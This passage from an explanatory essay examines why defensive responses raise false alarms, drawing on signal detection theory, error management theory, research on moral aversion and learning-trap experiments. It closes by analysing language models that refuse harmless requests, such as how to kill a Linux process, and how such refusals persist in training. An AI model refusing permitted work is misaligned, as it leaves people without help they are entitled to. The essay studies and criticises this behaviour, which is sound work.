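Biologists use this arithmetic to explain why healthy animals so often flee when there is no threat. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse imagines an impala that hears a noise behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be certainly a lion. Fleeing uses 300 kilocalories, and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 300,000. If fleeing gives complete protection, the impala should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 1,000.

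Nesse and George Williams named this the smoke-detector principle in 1994. People put up with a smoke alarm that goes off when they burn toast because a less sensitive one might miss a fire.

Nesse's figure of 999 false alarms in every 1,000 flights holds only for noises exactly at the threshold. The impala also flees from louder noises, some of which are very probably lions, so a smaller share of all its flights are false alarms. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, makes the same mistake with a response that uses 100 calories and prevents a loss of 10,000. The right threshold is a 1% chance of danger, but it does not follow that 99% of responses will be false alarms.

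Nesse's 2005 article also has calculations for all responses together, using the bell-curve model. In one, a tenth of cues come from real danger, a miss is a thousand times as harmful as a response, and sensitivity is 2. The best policy then hardly discriminates, responding to 99.96% of dangers and 91% of harmless cues, and 89% of its responses are false alarms.

Nesse then raises the sensitivity to 4 and finds that 65% of responses are still false alarms. He concludes that better sensitivity "improves things only a little", and writes that the false-alarm rate for harmless cues does not change. The second claim is wrong, and the error matters for whether false alarms are unavoidable. His 65% figure is correct only if the animal responds to about 21% of harmless cues, down from 91%. Out of 1,000 cues, 900 of them harmless, false alarms fall from about 820 to about 185. Their share of all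 responses falls much less because harmless cues far outnumber real dangers.

In this example, misses rise slightly as the impala's hearing improves, from 0.04% to 0.07% of dangers. An impala that can barely tell lions from warthogs does best to run from nearly everything, so it rarely ignores a lion, while one with better hearing can stay and graze more often.

The principle does not always favour more caution. Nesse notes that many towns ban parking beside fire hydrants, although the chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000. He suspects that the loss of parking outweighs the ban's benefit, and that towns might be safer if they put meters there and gave the money to the fire department. Some bodily defences are also dangerous in excess. A very high fever can cause seizures, so the best response to an uncertain infection may be a slightly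 weaker fever than the infection itself would call for.

Concluding that people's actual anxiety is set at the right level would require more evidence. Nesse says he could find no data on how much the cues of danger and safety overlap for any biological defence. Without such data, we can say that a well-designed defence might raise many false alarms, but not how many, or whether a particular person's panic attacks are among them.

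### Cautious action or distorted belief?

In 2000 the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss applied similar reasoning to human judgement and called it error management theory. If one kind of mistake regularly harmed our ancestors more than the other, natural selection should have favoured minds that lean towards the less harmful one. In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) give the example of people who sometimes mistake sticks for snakes but rarely snakes for sticks. They argue that such biases should be the norm among animals, since the two mistakes will hardly ever do exactly the same harm.

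Haselton and Buss focused mainly on courtship. They argued that men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest because a missed chance to reproduce harmed their male ancestors more than a rejection did. Their claim concerns what men believe as well as what they do.

That further claim is open to an objection. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, observe that people look before crossing a road even when they are almost certain that nothing is coming. They look because looking takes little effort, not because they believe there is a car. If they had to bet their lives on it, they would bet that there isn't. McKay and Efferson make the same point with the film star George Clooney, who in their example knows that exactly 2% of women would welcome his advances. If he thinks a missed opportunity is bad enough, he will hold no false beliefs and still approach every woman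 he meets, getting slapped 98% of the time.

In the formula, the costs belong in the threshold, and the probability of harm should depend only on the evidence and on how common harm is. Raising the probability because misses are costly counts the costs twice. If the policy with a sensitivity of 2 from the worked example overestimated the odds of harm tenfold while still treating misses as 50 times as costly as false alarms, it would refuse 42% of harmless requests instead of 9%. It would catch 96% of harmful ones instead of 74%, but its total cost would double, from about 2,200 to about 4,400.

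One reply is that accurate beliefs may not have been available. McKay and Efferson accept that biased beliefs could be useful if something prevents people from forming accurate ones, for example if the necessary brain tissue would take too many resources. Johnson and colleagues make the same reply and add that people often can't keep track of how likely each outcome is and how bad each error would be. They also suggest that a biased belief may be faster to use, or easier to evolve from what the brain already has. The reply is strongest where the stakes never change. If mistaking a snake for a stick is always equally bad, an inflated estimate with a neutral threshold leads to exactly the same actions as an accurate estimate with a cautious one. When the stakes vary, only the accurate estimate can be used for every decision.

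Haselton and Buss gave another reply in *Error management theory and the evolution of misbeliefs* (2009). A man who wrongly believes that a woman is interested may overcome his fear of rejection and court her, and she may then become interested. The false belief does something that a cautious policy could not. This seems plausible for courtship, but it is hard to extend to harm avoidance, because believing that a stick is a snake does not make the stick more dangerous.

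Behaviour alone rarely shows which account is right, because a lower threshold and a higher estimate produce the same actions. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) reports an experiment with 670 people in Zurich, designed to distinguish the two. A die roll set a hidden state to red with a probability of one third and blue otherwise. Participants received a private signal that was right 60% of the time, then guessed the state for money. In some sessions both errors cost the same. In others, wrongly guessing blue cost twice as much as wrongly guessing red, so red was the cautious guess.

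The formula shows how participants should have guessed from their own signals alone. A red signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. With equal costs the threshold is 2, so even someone who sees a red signal should guess blue. Doubling the cost of missing red halves the threshold to 1, so participants should then follow their signals, which would mean guessing red about 47% of the time. In the experiment, the share of red guesses rose from 16.9% to 58.8%. People responded strongly to the costs, if anything slightly too strongly, although some could also see earlier participants' guesses.

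Error management theorists have proposed that people evolved to be oversensitive to hidden agents, so the researchers tried to trigger a biased belief by changing the wording in some sessions to say that an unseen "we" would reward or punish people when the state was red. The wording had no detectable effect. The manipulation was mild, and a real sign of a hidden agent, such as a rustle in the grass, might do more, but the experiment gives good evidence that people act cautiously and none that their beliefs are distorted. Fox (2024) proposes a version of the theory that fits this pattern better, in which people inherit an ability to learn how bad different errors are and adjust their standard of evidence, rather than the biases themselves.

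### Sensitivity is not a fixed quantity

Both sides of this dispute agree that a good policy can have a false-alarm rate above zero. Neither explains how well people can tell a stick from a snake. The formula for the best threshold treats both the evidence and d′ as given.

Sensitivity can change within half a second. In *Mechanisms of False Alarm in Response to Fear Stimulus*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022) recorded the electrical brain activity of 20 students who saw pictures of real snakes and of similar toy ones. They found no significant difference between the responses to the two up to about 270 milliseconds after a picture appeared, but the responses differed between 300 and 500 milliseconds. They infer that false alarms arise in the early stage and disappear in the later one. They did not measure fear or avoidance, and a study of 20 people could easily miss a small early difference.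 Still, it is reasonable to think that a hiker who has to jump at once is on a worse ROC curve than one who can take a second look.

Learning can also change sensitivity, as it would for the forager who came to distinguish orange from yellow. A developer might accept 890 false refusals in order to catch 74 harmful requests. At a sensitivity of 2, that choice of criterion is correct, given how rare harm is and how bad misses are. But if the developer could have trained a model with a sensitivity of 4, 742 of those refusals and most of the misses were avoidable.

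## Must a cheap aversion keyed to a few features do worse than working out the consequences?

A policy can have low sensitivity because it ignores evidence that would take effort to use. For example, someone who recoils from every knife does not have to work out what each knife is for. Some psychologists think much of people's reluctance to hurt one another works this way, which would explain why people also hesitate to perform acts they know are harmless.

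### Stored values and simulated outcomes

Research on reinforcement learning, or learning from reward and punishment, distinguishes two ways of choosing an action. A model-free learner stores one value for each action in each kind of situation, and picks the action with the highest value. After acting, it moves the stored value part of the way towards the result:

new value = old value + α × (result − old value),

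where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose a child pushes a playmate, who falls over and cries, and this result counts as −10. With a learning rate of 0.3, the value of pushing drops from 0 to −3. A second push that ends in tears takes it to −5.1, and a third to −6.6. The child is now reluctant to push people and doesn't need to predict what would happen. This stored negative value is a cached aversion.

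A model-based learner instead uses a model of what leads to what to simulate the outcomes of each action, then picks the action with the best outcomes. If the playmate sits on a swing and asks for a push, a model-based child predicts a ride. A model-free child with a single stored value for "push a person" still has the value of −6.6. If a happy push counts as +5, the value rises above zero after three of them.

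Adults do this too. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, describes flipping the light switch on the way down to the cellar to replace the dead bulb. Flipping the switch has always worked before, and its stored value has not yet been updated to reflect the bulb's failure.

In 2013 the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each used this distinction to explain a puzzle about moral judgement. Most people accept turning a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. But about 90% say it is wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this would also kill one and save five. In Cushman's account, pushing people has a negative stored value because it has usually ended badly, and that value stays the same when a push would save five lives. Flipping switches has not usually ended badly, so it has no such negative value. *Can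 model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) sets out this account in detail.

*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) adds a third influence, a reflex that suppresses action when something bad is expected. Crockett compares the three influences to experts who each vote for an action. In the footbridge dilemma, simulating the outcomes favours pushing, while the stored value and the reflex both oppose it.

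### Pretend harm

The man on the footbridge really would die, so reluctance to push him is not clearly a false alarm. Acts that harm nobody make a better test. *Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment with 108 people in three groups. One group performed five pretend attacks: they hit an experimenter's "shin" with a hammer (a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica gun into his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. The second group watched someone else perform the attacks. The third made similar movements with no violent meaning, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife. Everyone knew the acts were harmless.

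The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which rises as blood vessels constrict under threat. The table gives the average change from its resting level.

| Group | While thinking about the coming act | Just after the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend harm | 34 | 10 |
| Performed other movements | 29 | −28 |

The most important comparison is between performing the attacks and watching them. If people were reacting to an imagined injury, they should have reacted about as strongly when someone else held the hammer. They reacted less strongly, and Cushman and colleagues conclude that part of the aversion is to the act itself. But performers and watchers reported equally large drops in mood. Performing also differs from watching in other ways, since few people want a stranger to see them pretend to shoot someone in the face.

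Only one participant refused to perform any of the acts. Most people felt the aversion and went ahead anyway, so strictly it was not a false alarm. It is less certain whether such feelings determine what people do. In *Killing for the greater good*, McDonald, Defever and Navarrete (2017) put 222 students into virtual-reality versions of the trolley cases and measured how much they sweated. Students deciding whether to push someone were more aroused than those deciding whether to flip a switch, and more aroused students were less likely to do the harmful thing. But the study found no statistically significant evidence that arousal explained the effect of the situation on their choices.

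Questionnaires give some further support. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) tried to separate aversion to harmful acts from aversion to their outcomes. As Ayars describes the study, people rated how upset they would be by events like stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife or seeing a footballer break a leg. Those who disliked the harmless acts more were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several, but dislike of injuries did not predict this unwillingness. Ayars points out that this is only a correlation, and that people who care strongly about rules against harm may dislike both the stage knife and the sacrifice.

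An aversion to the look and feel of an act would also cause misses. Cushman and colleagues give as examples signing a torture order and pressing a button that drops a bomb, since neither movement resembles hurting anyone.

### Avoiding shocks to a stranger

Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, tested how people learn which actions cause harm. They analysed 9,792 choices by 36 people, who tried to avoid painful electric shocks, sometimes to themselves and sometimes to a stranger. On each trial, a participant chose between two images. Each image usually led to its own coloured zone, but about 30% of the time it led to the other one. The participant then chose between two pictures in that zone, which led to either a shock or no shock. The chances of a shock kept drifting, so participants had to keep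 learning.

The two kinds of learner respond differently to the unusual trials. Suppose image A usually leads to the blue zone but this time leads to yellow, and a shock follows. A model-free learner becomes less likely to choose A again because a shock followed that choice, while a model-based learner becomes more likely to choose A because it is the best way to avoid the yellow zone.

People combined model-free and model-based learning. Lockwood and colleagues fitted a weight that would be 0 for a purely model-free learner and 1 for a purely model-based one. It averaged 0.55 when people were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger. The difference came from trials after a shock, when people abandoned their first choice more often if the shock had gone to the stranger. People may make less effort for strangers. Lockwood and colleagues do not rule this out, but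 they think it unlikely because people took just as long over their choices and behaved no differently after trials without a shock.

The model-free approach did not worsen results here. In simulations, purely model-free and purely model-based learners received about the same number of shocks, and the real participants did about as well for the stranger as for themselves. People may therefore rely on the method that takes less computation where it works well enough.

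The link between this kind of learning and moral judgement is weaker. People who most firmly rejected harming one person to help several used more model-free learning on the stranger's behalf, as Cushman's and Crockett's accounts would suggest. On another measure, though, several signs of model-free learning correlated with judging acts by how much the victim suffers. The theory would have predicted a correlation with judging acts by how unpleasant they would be to perform, but there was no reliable link.

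### Are people's aversions really so crude?

Ayars doubts that bad past experience with an act is enough to make people think it wrong. In one example, Sam goes to the same coffee shop every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. Sam may never go to a café again, but he won't think that people who do are behaving immorally. Ayars suggests that people must also recognize that an act breaks a rule before they morally condemn it, and that the aversion may give the rule its force. This is a good objection to cached aversion as a complete theory of moral judgement. But cached aversion can still explain false alarms, because if Sam stops going to cafés, he is avoiding safe ones whatever he thinks of the other customers.

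Ayars also objects that people with different histories make much the same judgements. In a survey of 8,778 people, men condemned acts like the footbridge push slightly less than women did, though one might expect the opposite because boys are involved in more violence than girls and watch more of it. Children condemn the push by the age of three, and people object just as much to pushing the man with a long pole, though hardly anyone has tried that. Ayars considers the reply that a few bad experiences, which almost every child has, may be enough to form the aversion. The learning rule supports this reply. With a learning rate of 0.3, ten pushes that end in tears bring the stored value to −9.7, and ninety more can lower it only to −10, so a rough childhood and a gentle one could leave nearly the same aversion. But if the reply is right, the theory predicts few differences that anyone could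 look for.

Ayars's remaining objection concerns intended harm. People think it worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. Cushman explained this by supposing that a stored value can attach to a goal, such as "harm a person", as well as to a movement. Ayars replies that harm people foresee but don't intend also hurts its victims, so people should have learned much the same aversion to it. The people who fired a fake gun also weren't trying to harm anyone, so an aversion to the goal of harming someone should have left them calm. Explaining both findings therefore requires stored values for movements and for goals.

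Railton argues that quick moral feelings may come from detailed models of people and situations, which the brain can run without conscious thought. His evidence comes from informal polls of about 40 students in his ethics classes.

| What it would take to save five people | Students who would do it |
|---|---|
| Push a man off a footbridge into a trolley's path | 41% |
| Beckon to a man so that he steps into its path and stops it | 42% |
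| Wave five people off the track, which leads another person to step onto it | 87% |
| Push a man onto a suicide bomber who is about to board a bus | 70% |

An aversion to pushing people does not explain why most students would push someone on the bus. It also does not explain why they objected to beckoning but not to waving, when the two gestures are almost the same. Railton suspects that the students were imagining what sort of person could do each thing. 79% said they would trust a friend less if the friend had beckoned, compared with 13% if the friend had waved.

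These were classroom polls, and the cases differ in many ways. A defender of cached aversion could also add a stored value for using someone as a means, which would distinguish beckoning from waving. But pushing the man onto the bomber also uses him as a means, so the defender would need another value for fighting off terrorists. An aversion with enough of these additions is no longer keyed to a few features.

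An aversion is cached if the learner uses it without working out consequences, and feature-keyed if it depends on only a few features of the case. These two properties usually go together, but they can be separated. A child who stores separate values for "push a person" and "push a person on a swing" still has cached aversions, but they depend on more features, so the child no longer balks at pushing someone on a swing. Only the use of too few features limits how well a policy can do.

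### What a summary leaves out

Let x be all the evidence about a case, and T(x) a summary of it, such as whether a request contains the word "kill". A policy that has x can compute T(x) and ignore the rest, so it can achieve any pair of hit and false-alarm rates that a policy with only the summary can. The best ROC curve for the summary can therefore touch the best curve for the full evidence but never rise above it.

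Whether the aversion does worse depends on which cases its features group together. A group's likelihood ratio is the average of its cases' likelihood ratios, weighted by how common each case is among harmless cases. Grouping loses no information about harm if those ratios are all the same, but if they differ, the policy has to treat strong and weak evidence of harm alike.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and that the word "kill" appears in 60 of the harmful requests and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. One rule refuses every request that contains the word. A second rule also checks the target, and refuses only if the target is a person.

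| Request | Harmful | Harmless | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kill", with a person as the target | 57 | 5 | 103 |
| "Kill", with any other target | 3 | 40 | 0.7 |
| No "kill" | 40 | 855 | 0.4 |

The five harmless requests in the top row might come from crime novelists, and the three harmful ones below them might come from someone who wants to kill the process that runs a hospital's alarms. Combining the first two rows gives a likelihood ratio of 12, which describes neither row well.

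The keyword rule produces 60 hits and 45 false alarms. The rule that checks the target produces 57 hits and 5 false alarms, which is three fewer hits and 40 fewer false alarms. A developer who can check the target can choose either rule. A developer who has only the keyword can cut false alarms to 5 only by answering a random eight out of nine "kill" requests, which would leave about 7 hits instead of 57.

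Even so, the extra check improves decisions only while a miss is less than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 5, the keyword rule's errors total 245 and the fuller rule's total 220. If each miss counts as 15, the totals are 645 and 650, so the developer should refuse every "kill" request whatever its target. When misses are this bad, the check still separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but its result no longer changes what the developer should do.

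### How much blurring does limited processing force?

So far the summary of each case has been arbitrary. Rate–distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication systems, gives the minimum number of errors for a learner that can use only a limited amount of information about each case.

Suppose that half of all berries are poisonous, that they look quite different from the safe ones, and that eating a poisonous berry is exactly as bad as wasting a safe one. A forager needs one bit of information per berry, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, to make no mistakes. With a capacity of R bits, less than one, the lowest possible error rate D satisfies

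R = 1 − H(D), where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

With a capacity of half a bit per berry, the forager gets at least 11% of berries wrong, and with a tenth of a bit, at least 32%. More examples will not help, because the forager already knows which berries are which and lacks only the capacity to use that knowledge every time.

In 2018 the cognitive scientist Chris Sims used the theory to explain generalization gradients. For a learner that makes the best use of a limited capacity, the chance of treating stimulus x as if it were y is proportional to

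P(y) × e^(−β × cost of treating x as y),

where P(y) is how often the learner gives response y overall, and β is larger when the learner has more capacity. Confusions become exponentially rarer as they become more costly. If the cost grows steadily with the distance between two stimuli, the result is Shepard's exponential curve. Shepard derived the curve for a learner who doesn't know where the harmful region ends. In Sims's derivation, the learner may know exactly where it ends and still blur the edge.

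Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman have applied the same mathematics to actions, and call the result policy compression. The chance of taking an action in a given case is proportional to

P(action) × e^(β × value of the action in that case).

The first term is the learner's habit, meaning how often it takes that action across all cases. The less capacity the learner has, the more its choices depend on this habit. Suppose e^β is 8 for a forager, and a right choice is worth 1 more than a wrong one. If half the berries are poisonous, the forager avoids half of all berries, and the odds that it avoids a particular safe one are 1 to 8, an 11% chance. If 81% are poisonous, the best policy avoids 90% of all berries, which multiplies those odds by 9 and raises the chance to 53%. The forager now avoids most safe berries, even though they are no harder to tell from poisonous ones, because avoiding is usually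 right and checking takes effort.

A tight enough limit on information forces false alarms, unless the learner accepts more misses. But deciding whether to avoid something never takes more than one bit, which is very little for a brain or a computer. The theory covers only the information that reaches the decision, not the work of extracting it. For example, a lawyer might need a week to answer the yes-or-no question of whether a contract contains a trap. To show that limited capacity makes someone's false alarms unavoidable, one would have to measure that person's capacity and show that no better method could extract the answer with the same effort.

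### When a cheap rule is good enough

A rule based on a few features loses no accuracy if those features carry all the relevant information. If size makes no difference to whether a green berry is safe, a forager who ignores the size of green berries is as accurate as one who measures it.

A rule that takes little computation to apply can also be based on earlier reasoning. Crockett describes learning algorithms called Dyna, in which a model-based learner simulates actions and uses the results to update its stored values. The child who has worked out what happens on a swing could learn a positive value for pushing there before ever trying it. Railton notes that where choices and rewards stay the same, a fully trained model-free learner can choose as well as a model-based one with less computation. A developer could likewise have a slow, careful reviewer, perhaps a language model that reasons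 before it answers, judge thousands of requests, and then train a fast filter on the verdicts. However, the filter must be able to use the features the verdicts depended on.

Working out consequences can also lead to errors. Crockett describes how people thinking through a plan tend to stop at the first painful outcome, so they don't consider what would have followed. Someone considering an operation may think about the incision but never get to the cure. Deliberation then produces a false alarm that a simple rule such as "follow the surgeon's advice" would have avoided. A learner that weighs many features can also go wrong when it has few examples, because it may mistake coincidences in those examples for signs of harm. The argument about summaries compares the best possible use of each kind of evidence, and actual learners often fall short of that.

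An aversion keyed to a few features must therefore do worse than another policy only where it ignores a difference that should change the decision and the other policy uses that difference well. Even then, a policy need not work out the consequences in every case. In the invented example, checking the target matters only for the 105 requests that contain "kill", so a developer could use the keyword to pick out those requests and check the target only in them. Similarly, most of the people holding the replica gun pulled the trigger even though their blood vessels tightened, because they knew the gun was a fake.

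## Why can a learner fail to discover that its alarms are false?

Anyone who fired the replica gun saw that the experimenter was unharmed, evidence they would have missed by refusing. In everyday life, where nobody says beforehand which dangers are fake, whether a learner acts or holds back determines which mistakes it can correct. Someone who wrongly thinks a dog is friendly will pet it and find out, while someone who wrongly thinks it is dangerous will cross the road and learn nothing about it.

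Experience therefore corrects misses more easily than false alarms. A learner could start with equal numbers of both and end up with mostly false alarms, even if it correctly interprets all the evidence it gets.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

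Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, give the example of a lecture series that is usually good. Someone whose first visit falls on a boring talk may never go back. Suppose a good talk is worth 1, a boring one is worth −5, and 10% of talks are boring. The average talk is then worth 0.4, so the series is worth attending. Yet a person who quits after their first boring talk has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of still attending after ten talks, and less than a 1% chance after fifty.

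Even a more patient learner often quits for good. Suppose a second person remembers every talk, weighs them all equally, and quits only when their total value falls below zero. One boring talk among the first five is enough to make this person quit, and the chance of that is 41%. The chance that the total never falls below zero is the average value of a talk divided by the chance of a good one, 0.4/0.9, or 44%. So 56% of such people eventually quit for good.

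The opposite mistake corrects itself. If most talks were boring and someone happened to hear a good one first, they would go again and soon learn the truth.

Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when a learner tries an unpromising option less often instead of abandoning it. Most learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule also underestimate such an option. Because the effect does not depend on faulty reasoning, it is a plausible source of false alarms in any learner that learns only from what it tries.

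### Learning which beans are good

Fazio, Eiser and Shook tested this in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004) with a computer game called BeanFest. In the first experiment, 88 students tried to survive in a world of beans that varied in shape and number of speckles. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy, and eating a bad one removed 10. The students saw each of 36 beans three times and learned a bean's effect only if they ate it. No simple rule, such as "avoid speckled beans", separated the good from the bad.

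Afterwards, the students classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones. In signal detection terms, this is a hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 39%, or a sensitivity of about 1.0 and a criterion of −0.23. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have classified about 70% of each kind correctly.

Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people learn bad beans better because they pay more attention to bad outcomes. Half of the 208 students saw only the effects of beans they accepted, and the other half also learned what each rejected bean would have done. The first group again learned the bad beans better than the good ones. If attention were the cause, the second group should have done the same, but it learned both kinds equally well. The two groups did not differ detectably in how closely their answers matched the beans'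 values overall, so one-sided feedback seems to have changed which mistakes people made more than how many they made.

Two further experiments encouraged some students to take more risks. In one, students drew paths through mazes, such as a mouse's route to cheese or its escape from a hawk, and then played either to make gains or to avoid losses, to match their mazes. Those with the food mazes accepted 69% of beans, compared with 56% for the others, and had a smaller gap between good and bad beans. In the other, the gap shrank when good beans added 10 points and bad beans subtracted only 2, instead of the reverse. The gap did not disappear in either experiment.

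Students in the first experiment judged about 63% of beans they had never seen to be bad. A similar bias remained even among students with full feedback, so one-sided feedback does not fully explain it. The students seem to have given more weight to a new bean's resemblance to a bad bean than to its resemblance to a good one.

### Learning traps

The beans looked similar, so the students had little reason to form a rule. When learners can form a rule, one-sided feedback can have a worse effect, because a rule that is too broad can keep them from having the experiences that would narrow it.

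In a 2015 experiment, Rich and Gureckis asked 101 people to collect honey from cartoon bees with four features, such as striped or spotted bodies and two or six legs. Bees were dangerous only if they had a particular combination of two features, for example spots and six legs. Harvesting from a friendly bee earned 2 cents, and harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10. Someone who avoids every spotted bee will never be stung, but also never discover that spotted bees with two legs are friendly.

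In a final test, people who had learned only from the bees they approached chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for people who had also learned about the bees they avoided. The first group's choices also fitted a one-feature rule more closely. This looks like a loss of sensitivity as well as a lower criterion, since people who ignore the legs can't tell friendly spotted bees from dangerous ones.

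A computer model of the task made the same error when it received feedback only on the bees it approached, but not when it received feedback equally often on randomly chosen bees. In the model, then, a shortage of examples did not cause the error.

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) defines a learning trap as a false belief that persists despite extensive experience. About 20% of participants learned the correct two-feature rule, while about 45% settled on a one-feature rule.

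The proportions depend on the task and on what happens early in it. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention*, used bees with three features and varied the order of the first 24 bees, with about 75 people in each version. The table shows which rules people followed in the final test. The rest followed neither consistently.

| Feedback during learning | Order of the first bees | Correct two-feature rule | Too-broad one-feature rule |
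|---|---|---|---|
| After every choice | Random | 72% | 5.3% |
| Only after approaching | Random | 48% | 21.3% |
| Only after approaching | Every safe kind came before the first dangerous bee | 54% | 28.9% |
| Only after approaching | One safe kind came only after several dangerous bees | 40% | 42.7% |

In the last version, a single feature seemed at first to predict every sting. The bees that could have corrected this impression came later, by which time anyone following the one-feature rule would avoid them. But this trap was no less common when every safe kind of bee appeared first than when the order was random.

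The first row bears most directly on whether false alarms are unavoidable. People with the same perceptual abilities, shown the same bees, rarely fell into the trap when they learned what they had missed. The trap explains why false alarms lasted among those who fell into it, but it does not show that those false alarms were unavoidable.

### When is it worth testing an alarm?

A learner that keeps avoiding harmless bees could discover its mistake by approaching a few that seem dangerous. This risks a miss now to prevent false alarms later, which is not always worthwhile.

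*How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) used a version in which honey earned 1 point and a sting lost 5. Each of the 16 kinds of bee appeared four times in a round. A one-feature rule wrongly avoids four friendly kinds, so it gives up 16 of the 48 points available. Suppose a learner using this rule tests one doubtful bee at the start of a round, and finding it friendly would reveal the correct rule. The learner would gain 16 points if the bee is friendly and lose 5 if it isn't, so the test is worthwhile if the chance that the bee is friendly exceeds 5/21, or about 24%. In a round ten times as long, the chance need only exceed about 3%.

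A learner with a long future should test many of its alarms. But if a mistake could kill the learner, even a long future may not justify a single test. A forager who suspects that a mushroom is deadly is right to leave it alone, though this may mean never learning that it is edible.

Children seem more willing than adults to take the risk. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that, in a task with a learning trap, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true pattern better.

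Other people can also provide the missing evidence. Budiono and colleagues let people who had settled on an incorrect one-feature rule play another round. In two of their experiments, none of those who continued alone learned the correct rule. When 25 others watched the choices of a partner who followed it, about a third learned it, though they never saw what happened to the partner. In a later experiment, the researchers also told people the partner's rule, and 80% learned it. Some people whose partner followed a different one-feature rule switched to that rule, which was also wrong.

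### Precautions that preserve fear

Fear normally weakens when the feared thing appears repeatedly and nothing bad follows, a process psychologists call extinction. Staying away can prevent this. Taking a precaution each time can too, because the person may credit the precaution for their safety.

Bayes' rule supports this reasoning. Suppose a dangerous light brings a shock half the time and a harmless one never does. Ten appearances without a shock cut the odds that a light is dangerous to about a thousandth of what they were. If a person presses a button that blocks nine out of ten shocks, the same ten appearances cut the odds only to about 60% of what they were. If the button blocks every shock, the odds don't change at all, because dangerous and harmless lights look the same.

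Peter Lovibond and colleagues demonstrated this protection from extinction in people in 2009. *Training discrimination diminishes maladaptive avoidance of innocuous stimuli* cites their work in arguing that avoidance helps maintain anxiety disorders by keeping people from learning that their beliefs about danger are wrong or exaggerated.

### Teaching people to tell the difference

Therapists can weaken such false alarms without waiting for the person to take a risk. One survivor of a head-on collision at night had intrusive memories of it whenever he saw bright lights against a dark background. In therapy, he looked at many such lights and practised noticing how each differed from the headlights he remembered.

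The 2017 experiment in *Training discrimination* tested a simple version of this with 78 people. Half did 30 trials in which they saw two shapes in quick succession and said whether the two differed in shape, in colour or not at all. A control group saw the same shapes but matched them with words. Everyone then learned that triangles at one end of a scale from white to black came with an electric shock and those at the other end were safe. Finally, they saw the safe triangles and triangles in six shades in between, and could press the space bar to avoid a possible shock, although none of these triangles ever came with a shock.

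The researchers analysed avoidance in the 66 people who had clearly learned which triangles were dangerous. Both groups avoided a triangle more often the closer it was to the dangerous shades, but the trained group avoided triangles near the safe end less often than the control group did. According to the fitted curves, a typical person avoided a shade in the middle of the range about 50% of the time after the control task and 21% after the training.

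This evidence is encouraging but weak. The gap in the middle of the range was not statistically significant on its own. The curves differed significantly in shape, but that result only just passes the usual test (estimate 0.13, standard error 0.07). Nobody measured avoidance before the training, so the groups may already have differed.

The training also did not change how strongly people expected a shock. If it had taught them to recognize harmless shades, their expectations should have fallen too. They may instead have become more willing to go without the precaution, which would be a change of criterion. Alternatively, the researchers suggest that two showings of each shade may have been too few safe experiences to change expectations.

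### Do language models fall into the same trap?

When a language model refuses to explain how to kill a Linux process, nobody gets to see that the answer would have been harmless. If the model learned only from the consequences of its answers, it could not learn from this refusal that the request was safe, just as the students who never ate a good bean could not learn that it was good.

Developers can give a model the feedback it misses when it refuses a request. They can collect requests it has refused, judge which were harmful, and train it on those judgements. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, describes an earlier training method that rewarded a model based on whether it had correctly refused, so both refusals and answers received feedback. Developers can also write harmless requests that contain the words that trigger refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*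 (2026), 248 such requests were enough to reduce false refusals.

A label on a refused request is someone's judgement of what would have happened, whereas full feedback in the bean game told students what a rejected bean would really have done. If the labellers are too cautious, the model will learn their false alarms.

Labels may also fail to help if the model never tries the right response. In reinforcement learning, a model often makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training favours the attempts that earn more reward than the group's average. Suppose a model refuses some kind of harmless request 999 times in 1,000. In a group of 16 attempts, there is a 1.6% chance that it answers at least once. If all 16 are refusals and earn the same low reward, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from them.

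Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, found a trap of this kind in small language models playing a puzzle game. A key usually opened a chest, but after two failures it was better to try another tool, such as a hammer. When the models' original training data contained this switch in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, none of 90 training runs learned it. Training made the switch rarer, because it kept rewarding the key. With four or eight times as much training, however, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch.

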